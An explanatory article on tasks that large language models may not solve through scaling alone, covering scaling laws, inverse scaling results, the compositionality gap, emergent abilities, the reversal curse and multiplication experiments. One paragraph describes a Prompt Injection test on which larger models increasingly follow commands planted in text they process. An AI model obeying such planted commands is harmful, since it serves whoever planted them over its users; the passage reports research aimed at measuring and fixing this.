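# Tasks that large language models fail to solve through scaling alone

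## What it means to say that scaling alone will not solve a task

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For several years, the most dependable way to get a better model was to make the network bigger and train it on more text with more computation. In July 2023, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) listed sixteen open challenges in the field. One of them, "Tasks Not Solvable By Scale", concerns where this approach might stop working.

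Scale here means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. Scaling alone means increasing these without changing the training objective, the architecture, or the way people use the finished model.

### Loss and scaling laws

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the training measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other token in the text. The loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging, one with a probability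 of 0.1 adds 2.3, and one with a probability of 1 adds nothing, so a lower loss is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the same process as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute grow, provided the other quantities do not hold it back. The curve is a power law. A common form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses, is

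L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute (or the parameters, or the data), L∞ is a floor that remains however large C becomes, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the returns come. In many experiments α is small. Suppose it is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it takes about a million times the compute. The returns are poor but very regular, and developers can plan around them. Kaddour and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast the performance of GPT-4 from smaller models, some of which had used only a ten-thousandth of its compute.

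Loss is still falling. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. This drop should not all be credited to scale. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute. At Anthropic, better algorithms have contributed more than raw compute. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

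### Why a lower loss need not mean a better score

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and the tokens that answer any one kind of question are a tiny part of the total. A model can therefore lower its average loss by getting better at names, idioms and the layout of computer code without getting better at long multiplication. The objective also rewards the likely continuation, which is not always the true one. If a misconception is common in the training text, a better predictor will reproduce it more faithfully. Kaddour and colleagues attribute this conjecture to Lin and colleagues, who called such answers "imitative falsehoods". A model with a high loss can also still be capable. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss and might still be capable of almost anything.

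It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data on how task scores change with loss, and found a close fit to a linear trend only 39% of the time. In the other 61% of cases, scores may still have improved, but a straight line through the small models' results would have been a bad forecast for the large ones. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could also alter the trend completely.

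*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, also cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss did correspond to capability, even across architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. So loss is a fair guide to capability among models trained on the same data, but a much weaker one across models trained on different data.

### The three patterns in the 2023 list

Kaddour and colleagues define their category as tasks "*seemingly* not solvable by further data/model scaling" (emphasis theirs), and add that whether such tasks will always exist is "still somewhat speculative". They consider only autoregressive Transformers, which generate each token from the tokens before it and use the architecture behind nearly all large language models. They discuss three patterns that such tasks might share, but do not name a set of unsolvable tasks.

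In inverse scaling, performance on a task gets worse as models grow and their loss falls. Lin and colleagues found it when they tested models of increasing size for truthfulness, and a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, later gathered eleven more datasets that show it.

Compositional tasks require a model to combine the answers to several smaller questions. Press and colleagues measured how often a model answers all the smaller questions correctly but still gets the overall answer wrong, which they call the compositionality gap. In the GPT-3 family, larger models improved faster on the smaller questions than on combining the answers, so the gap did not close. Dziri and colleagues argued more broadly that training on prediction does not in general produce systematic problem-solving.

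Memorisation in place of generalisation is the most tentative of the patterns. Larger models memorise more of their training text, so Kaddour and colleagues wondered whether some tasks gain nothing from size. They suggested counterfactual tasks, which change one condition of a familiar problem, such as doing arithmetic in base 2. They left open whether scaling would help or hurt. A larger model may rely more on what it has memorised, but developers usually enlarge the dataset along with the model, and a larger dataset may contain more of the unusual cases.

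Inverse scaling means that scores fall as models get larger, whereas compositional failure and memorisation are explanations of why a model goes wrong. Either explanation could be true of a task on which scores are steadily rising.

### Present failure, failure at scale and impossibility

"Language models can't do this" may mean that current models fail, that larger models of the same kind would also fail, or that no model of this kind could succeed. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

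To show that current models fail a task, a researcher needs to test the best models available, using clear instructions and questions that were not in the training data. The result is reliable but soon becomes outdated, because it covers only the models tested.

To show that larger models would also fail, the researcher needs scores from a series of models that differ in size and little else, and a reason to expect the trend to continue past the largest of them. The reason is harder to establish, but without it the claim is an extrapolation, and the figures from Lourie and colleagues give grounds for caution about extrapolations.

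Showing that success is impossible requires a proof about the architecture or the training objective, because no number of test results can establish it. The proof holds only as far as its assumptions match real models and real use. Kaddour and colleagues cite a proof by Asher and colleagues that language models cannot learn entailment (what follows from what) as formal semantics defines it, because of words like "every". That proof does not establish how many ordinary questions about entailment a model will get right.

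A study by Zhang and colleagues, also in the 2023 review, shows the difference between these claims. They trained a model on logic problems and proved that the network had enough capacity to solve them, which ruled out impossibility. The trained model still failed because it had learned statistical regularities in the problems instead of the rules of inference. Neither the proof nor the test shows whether a larger network trained the same way would have learned the rules, which is the question that matters most for scaling.

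### What a curve can and cannot settle

Most of the evidence on larger models plots score against scale. As scale increases, the score may rise steadily, stay flat (often at the level of random guessing), fall (inverse scaling), fall and then recover (U-shaped scaling), or rise and then fall (inverted-U scaling). It may also stay near chance for several model sizes and then jump, which researchers call an emergent ability if the jump could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores.

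The left half of a U-shaped curve looks the same as inverse scaling, and the stretch before a jump looks the same as a flat line. A researcher whose largest model sits at the bottom of the U can't tell whether a larger one would do better. For example, *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) notes that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect.

An average score can also stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in several tests by difficulty. With scale, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and later rose again. For a while these trends offset each other and the overall score barely changed. It rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to rise again.

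A flat or falling curve is stronger evidence that scaling alone will not solve a task when the range of model sizes is wide and a finer measure, such as the share of intermediate steps the model gets right, is also flat. A rising curve can still level off well short of a perfect score.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

One piece of arithmetic accounts for many flat lines and sudden jumps. Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent of one another, and nothing ever corrects them. The whole answer is then right with probability p^n. For a task of 100 steps:

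| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

If p climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 across a series of models, the error rate per step falls tenfold, yet the score on the whole task is still below 1% and looks flat on a graph. A little more progress of the same kind then raises the score sharply. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* offers a similar explanation for emergent abilities, in which a task may have several key steps and the model fails until it is large enough to handle every one.

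The formula also implies that a model with any p below 1 will usually fail once a task is long enough. It has even odds of completing roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 690 at p = 0.999. It is therefore always possible to make a problem long enough that a model usually fails. Such a failure does not show that scale has stopped helping, because p may still be moving towards 1 as models grow.

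Both assumptions are questionable. Errors often cluster, because a model that misinterprets a rule will misapply it every time. Models can also correct their own errors. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, its effective p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%, even though its initial error rate is unchanged.

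### What does not count as scaling alone

Checking and repair depend mostly on how people train and use a model after pretraining, the first stage of training. Several methods for this later training and use have appeared or become far more important since 2023.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, so that it can build on each one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers train a reasoning model, usually in this way, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Models may also have tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses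 the word "harness" for the software around the model that calls those tools and passes back the results. Developers can also increase reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and some people call that scaling too, but these increases change how the model is trained or used, so they fall outside scaling alone.

Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively, according to Faisal. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, reached a lower loss of about 0.876 and scored 137. Scale therefore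 seems to have raised the score, but by less than reasoning training did.

Ivanov found a similar split in 19 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and other training after pretraining, because he sees so little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He mentions a worry that the shape of OpenAI's chart is partly a measurement artefact, but he doubts it.

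If that reading is right, scale is not the obvious explanation for why a failure disappeared in those years. The actual cause is harder to identify, because Epoch AI notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that more test-time compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Comparing models released before and after that period therefore cannot separate their effects.

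## What happens to test scores as models grow

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The best-known evidence that larger models can do worse at a task than smaller ones comes from a public contest, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Each entry included at least 300 prompts with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on it. The organisers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes, but no second or grand prizes. Scores fell with model size on many of the tasks, but the entrants didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter outside a test.

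Someone who tries enough prompts will find some that GPT-3 fails by chance. The organisers therefore also ran each task on models that entrants could not use, including DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and private models from Anthropic. Training compute across all the models ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

Inverse scaling is also easy to fake by marking wrong answers as right, because a better model then loses points for being correct. As a check, paid workers answered at least 50 random examples from each winning task and agreed with the official answers 98% to 100% of the time.

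### Four proposed causes

In ten of the eleven winning tasks, the model picks one of two answers, so guessing scores about 50%. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the tasks by what they thought caused the failures.

A strong prior, learned from text that a model has seen many times, can override the instruction in its prompt. In the Memo Trap task, the model must complete a quote so that it ends in "heavy", given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have learned the proverb better and are more likely to choose "fonder". Accuracy fell as models grew in nearly every model family.

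Modus Tollens tests the logical rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. One prompt states that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It then asks whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get this wrong, and larger models may have learned the mistake from them. Accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as models grew. The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the right answer to every question in the set is "yes", so a small model can get full marks without any logic by always answering yes.

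NeQA takes ordinary quiz questions and inserts the word "not". For example, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models guess. Larger models have learned that beagles are dogs but ignore the "not", so they choose "dog", which answers the original question (the distractor task) instead of the negated one.

Hindsight Neglect begins with ten solved but misleading problems about whether a bet was wise. In all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model can get them right by looking only at the outcome. In the last question, which breaks the pattern, David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he won. The bet was still bad, with an expected loss of $46.70. Models scored around chance until about 10^22 operations and then fell below it, apparently because they had become good enough to pick up the pattern.

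These causes are inferred from the wording of the tasks and the shape of the curves. The organisers did not test them by training models with and without each suspected cause.

### Larger models reversed some of the trends

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the same eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. The largest model has 540 billion parameters (540B) and took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly five times the compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six (a U-shaped curve), and rose at every size on one, a set of simple algebra problems. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on six of the eleven tasks. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt includes one worked example with its reasoning written out.

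| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, with worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Modus Tollens | 100% | 0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | 89.0% |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | 97.1% |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 83.4% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 71.4% |

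Into the Unknown and Redefine are two of the four tasks on which scores still fell as models grew. Into the Unknown tests whether a model can pick which of two facts would help answer a question, and larger models tend to choose the one already in the prompt. Redefine tests whether a model can use a new meaning for a familiar symbol, such as by giving the first digit of π after the prompt sets π = 462.

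Some of these curves fit the label "U-shaped" only loosely. McKenzie and colleagues objected that on three of the six tasks, including Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The 540B model beat the 1B model on only two tasks, Hindsight Neglect and one about rounding to significant figures. On three of the six, only the 540B model shows any upturn. Wei and colleagues themselves warn that a U-shaped curve does not mean that a task is solved.

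### The distractor account

Wei and colleagues offer a hypothesis, which they call speculative, for why scores fall and then recover. In their account, a prompt may contain a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the intended one but leads to the wrong answer. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess and score about 50%. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and because they do it consistently, they score below 50%. The largest models can do the intended task and ignore the distractor, so their scores rise again.

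On NeQA, the distractor task is to answer as if the "not" were missing. The 62B model scored 29%, so reversing all its answers would have raised its score to 71%. It had much of the knowledge it needed but used it to answer the question without the "not".

McKenzie and colleagues think this account fits NeQA and Hindsight Neglect, but they are less sure about Memo Trap and Modus Tollens. A larger model might learn when to trust the prompt over its memory, or it might equally reproduce its training text ever more faithfully. The account also gives no way to work out how large a model must be before its score recovers, so it can explain a U-shaped curve only after the fact.

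"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" predicts that performance on one task, Prompt Injection, will keep getting worse as models grow. In this task, the model must ignore a command planted in the text it is processing. Performance improved up to about 10^21 training operations and then declined, apparently because better models are also better at following the planted command. The paper suggests changing the training method, rather than the scale, so that instructions are marked off from other text.

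### Changing the prompt, and newer models

With a single worked example in the prompt, PaLM's scaling curves on all four remaining inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat, and the 540B model's score on Redefine rose from 44% to 69%. Spelling out the reasoning in the example helped more on most tasks. On Modus Tollens, even the 1B model then scored above 99%. This fits the distractor account, since an example shows the model which task it is meant to do.

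Scale still mattered. With the same worked reasoning, the 1B model scored 54% on NeQA, while the 540B model scored 89%. Someone also had to write the reasoning by hand for each task. When Wei and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" instead, only two tasks clearly improved, and the 540B model's score on NeQA dropped to 35%.

GPT-4 had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues report that it was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM 540B had scored below chance. On Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. They had no details of GPT-4's size or training, so none of these results can be attributed to scale.

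By 2025, several of these failures had disappeared. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, on nine of the eleven tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect. On Memo Trap, more reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The experiment varied reasoning length rather than model size, so its results do not extend the PaLM curves.

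### The compositionality gap

A rising score can also hide a weakness that scale is not fixing. To answer "What is the capital of the country where Chopin was born?", a model needs to know that Chopin was born in Poland and that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, and it needs to combine the two facts.

The compositionality gap isolates that last step, because it counts only the cases where the model gets all the smaller questions right.

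The gap is worth measuring because it can stay the same while scores rise. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 200 out of 1,000 questions and answers 120 of those 200 in full. Its gap is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Now suppose a larger model knows both facts for 600 of the questions and answers 360 of those in full. Leaving lucky guesses aside, its score is 36%, three times the small model's 12%, but its gap is still 40%.

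Press and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the GPT-3 family. Larger models scored higher because they knew more facts, not because they were better at combining them. If the gap stayed constant at 40%, a model that knew every fact would still score only 60%. The GPT-3 results don't show whether the gap stays constant in much larger models.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

On other tasks, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb. Abilities that appear this way are called emergent, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of examples.

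Scores on some tests stay low until models reach a certain scale, then rise sharply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until the 13B version, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Google's LaMDA models needed 68B parameters and 10^23 operations to rise above that level. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer scored no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Some of this sharpness may come from gaps between model sizes. There is no GPT-3 between 13B and 175B, so a gradual rise between those sizes would look like a jump.

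Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If a model's accuracy per digit climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, then by the p^n formula its score on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 59%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the curves became smooth when Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures such as cross-entropy loss. They accepted that some real jumps might exist.

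Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers was falling while their accuracy was still flat. They did not think this was the whole explanation, because scores also jump on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the objection directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. The other four tests were exam questions and maths word problems, each in English and in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. That figure depends on the training text and how it was split into tokens, so it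 can't be compared with OpenAI's losses on its own code. Large and small models with the same loss got about the same scores.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. This continuous measure turned upwards at the same threshold. But another, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, was already improving before the threshold. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task. This is a fair point, because a model that stops making confident guesses and gives each of four options 25% will improve its Brier score without learning any answers.

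At least some thresholds must be real, because some tasks need a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of computation in a network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer with too few layers cannot solve, whichever metric is used to score it. The problem is artificial, however, and does not show that the jumps on MMLU or arithmetic have the same cause.

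The disagreement affects how to read a flat accuracy curve. If the scoring is responsible, a finer measure should show any progress that accuracy hides. If there are thresholds in loss, the finer measure can also stay flat until the ability appears. On either view, flat accuracy alone is weak evidence of a limit.

### Long-winded answers

The contest tasks were built to make larger models fail. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary benchmarks, using 31 models with 0.5B to 405B parameters. On 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%), models of up to 10B beat models of 70B or more, by an average of 28 percentage points.

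Hakim suspected that the larger models made mistakes because they wrote too much, as their answers to these problems were 59% longer than the smaller models'. Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction raised the large models' accuracy from 40% to 67% and lowered the small models' by about 3 points, which cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. On school maths problems and university-level science questions, the large models moved ahead. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap did not narrow.

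An intervention is better evidence of a cause than a curve, but this one is weakened by how Hakim picked the problems, which were ones that large models had done badly on with the standard prompt. Any rewording changes some answers, and on problems picked this way the changes will tend to help the large models and hurt the small ones. Part of the 26-point gain may therefore not come from brevity. Hakim could have measured how much by testing a reworded prompt that left answer length unchanged. Hakim also notes that the four large models were unusually prone to long answers, so the effect is probably smaller in general.

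If the explanation is right, the larger models can solve these problems. Hakim suggests that the wordiness comes from training on human ratings, because raters tend to reward thorough answers. In that case, the failure would come from training after pretraining, not from scale itself.

Similar reversals occur in models that process images as well as text. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports 375 reversals among 10,434 comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same family.

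### Cause, and sizes nobody has tested

Plotting scores against model size does not show why they rise or fall. Repetitive Algebra was the only contest task on which PaLM improved at every size, yet scores on it fell with size in GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models. Size alone can't explain opposite trends over overlapping ranges, so some other difference between the models must matter, perhaps their training data. Later training can also affect the trend. On a task that asks models to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes, McKenzie and colleagues found stronger inverse scaling in some models fine-tuned to follow instructions. To separate these influences, researchers have to train models that differ in one respect at a time.

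A trend in scores may not continue in models larger than those tested. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that uses the text on both sides of a word. Wei and colleagues recount that PaLM 540B later scored above chance, although it processes text in one direction, as GPT-3 does. PaLM 540B took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

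## What training experiments and proofs show

Much of the work with controlled training experiments concerns two tasks that models struggle with: recalling a fact in the opposite order from their training text, and multiplying long numbers.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about people who do not exist, so that no model could already know them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne") and 30 that put the name first, with 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked about every fact in both orders. The largest model (175B) gave these results:

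| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For the facts that put the name first, the team also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the set. They found no significant difference at any of four model sizes, from 350M to 175B parameters. Because this measure is finer than accuracy and stayed flat over a 500-fold range of sizes, it is much better evidence of a limit than a flat accuracy curve alone. Paraphrases did not help, nor did adding other facts stated in both orders as a hint. The team also tried a larger set of 40,000 documents, though only on the smallest model, and it did not help.

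The models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, but not when they have to recall it from their weights. Given the statement and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size answered 97% to 100% of the reversed questions correctly.

Fine-tuning on a few dozen invented facts is not much like pretraining, so Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked for her famous son. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the gap is wider than the two percentages suggest. This test is weaker evidence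 about the cause than the fine-tuning experiment, because outsiders do not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

### Why a larger model gets the same training signal

Training on "A is B" makes the network more likely to produce B after A, but does not reward it for producing A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update stores information about B in the model's representation of A, but does not store information about A in its representation of B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a proof by Zhu and colleagues that, in a simplified one-layer model, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above that of a random guess.

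If this is the cause, adding parameters should not help, because a larger network gets the same one-way training signal. More text helps only if it states the fact in the reverse order. Famous facts usually appear in both orders, but Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that many facts appear rarely or only once, even in text from the whole internet. More data therefore reduces the number of facts affected without removing the cause.

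### Remedies that change the training

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse. Reversing the order of all the words would turn "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the better versions reverse the order of longer chunks and keep the word order within each chunk. Fine-tuning a 7B model on randomly chosen chunks raised its success rate from 0% to 99% at naming an invented person from a description, and from 4% to 70% at giving the description from the name.

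Real facts were harder. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4B models with and without reversed text, using the same amount of computation. Given ten tries per parent, the model trained without reversed text named the celebrity child at least once for 3.9% of parents, compared with 10.4% for the model trained with it. Adding reversed text doubles the number of training tokens, but it isn't scaling alone, because the model learns to predict text backwards from half of them.

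Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained a 1B model on forward facts ("The name of Alice's husband is Bob") and on sentences that carry no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The training data contained no reversed text, but the model correctly answered about 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with roughly zero before.

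The method is fragile. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. Success was close to 100% when each name was a single token, but only 10% when names were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut: it repeated the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Ma and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the reverse direction this way, but their proof fixes the attention weights and assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations.

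A model that passes the reversal test may still not have learned that "A is B" implies "B is A". *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied another remedy, training a model to restore words hidden from a sentence. This training raised the reversal score of Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, from near zero to 45% on the invented celebrities from the 2023 study. The score fell back to zero when A was never hidden, so the gain depended on training the model to predict A from B.

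Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the model's internal representations. The representations of a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seems to store the two directions as separate entries, although the classifier could detect only linear relationships. The study did not cover reversed text or the identity bridge, so those remedies may work differently.

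All three studies used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the GPT-4 result dates from 2023. These results don't show how often the frontier models of 2026 still fail this way. A model that first looks up the fact with a search tool should avoid the problem, because the fact is then in its prompt.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

The compositionality gap concerned questions with two steps. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied longer tasks, including multiplication and logic puzzles, by drawing each one as a computation graph. Every node in the graph is an intermediate value, and arrows lead to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the steps are:

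1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63.
2. Split 63 into the digit 3 and a carry of 6.
3. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
4. Add the carry to get 34.
5. Join 34 and 3 to get 343.

Step 3 does not need the results of steps 1 and 2, so it can happen at the same time. The other four have to happen in order, which makes this graph four steps deep. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly all products up to a certain size, such as three digits by three. The model was almost perfect on problems of those sizes that had been held back for testing, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same thing happened when the training examples included every step of the working. Training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, brought no improvement.

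More examples and longer training therefore did not teach this model a general method. The experiment did not vary the model's size, so it cannot show that a larger model would also have failed.

### Familiar pieces and compounding errors

Dziri and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the model matches parts of a problem to calculations in its training data, without learning the rules that connect them. They found that the sub-calculations behind correct answers had appeared there more often than those behind wrong answers. Even when the model answered four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems correctly, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. But the link with training frequency is a correlation, and the team had no access to the model's internals to check how it reached its answers.

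The other explanation is that small errors accumulate. When Dziri and colleagues traced wrong values back through the graph, they found that more came from a correct operation on a wrong input than from a mistake in the operation. They also proved a version of the p^n formula that allows for recovery from errors.

If a model gets a step wrong with probability ε and corrects a wrong value with probability at most c, its success rate on very long problems can be no higher than c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because they count only recovery by luck. A model that checked its work and had an ε of 0.01 and a c of 0.09 would have a ceiling of 90%, however long the problem. The proof also applies to any process that makes errors at a fixed rate, including a person working by hand. Like the p^n formula, it does not show that scale has stopped helping.

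### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Later studies trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. These studies show what goes wrong during learning, but they don't address the failure on larger problems because they trained and tested on numbers of the same length.

With ordinary training, the two-layer model in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) got fewer than 1% of products completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It quickly learned the first and last digits of the answer but never learned the middle ones. The last digit depends on only one product of two digits, while the fourth from the right depends on ten, including those that affect it through carries. A 12-layer model also failed to learn the middle digits.

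Two changes to the training solved the problem without making the model any larger. In one, Bai and colleagues began with written steps in the training examples and removed a few more at each stage until only the question and answer remained, and accuracy reached 100%. In the other, they trained the model to predict the running total for each column alongside the answer, without showing it any written steps, and accuracy reached 99%. The two-layer network had enough capacity to solve the problem, but ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

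Their comparison of sizes is less conclusive. Both models were tiny, and Bai and colleagues mention a 2B model that another team had fine-tuned to 95% accuracy. They treat this as another plateau short of perfection, but 95% is far above 1%. The two set-ups may differ in more than size, so the gap does not prove that scale helps, but it makes it hard to claim that scale has no effect.

A much smaller change, putting a space between the digits so that 0123 became 0 1 2 3, also worked in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026). The model had 4.8 million parameters and still used no chain of thought. Its accuracy on four-digit by four-digit products rose from 1% in a single run without the spaces to 78%, 80% and 89% in three runs with them, a difference far larger than the variation between runs.

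Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the space gives the model somewhere to work out the next digit. Without it, the same internal state has to represent one digit and predict the next. They have not yet tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that extra tokens allow. They found that the model keeps track of the carry at these spaces. When they replaced the internal state at one space with the state from a problem that had a different carry, the model's digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases.

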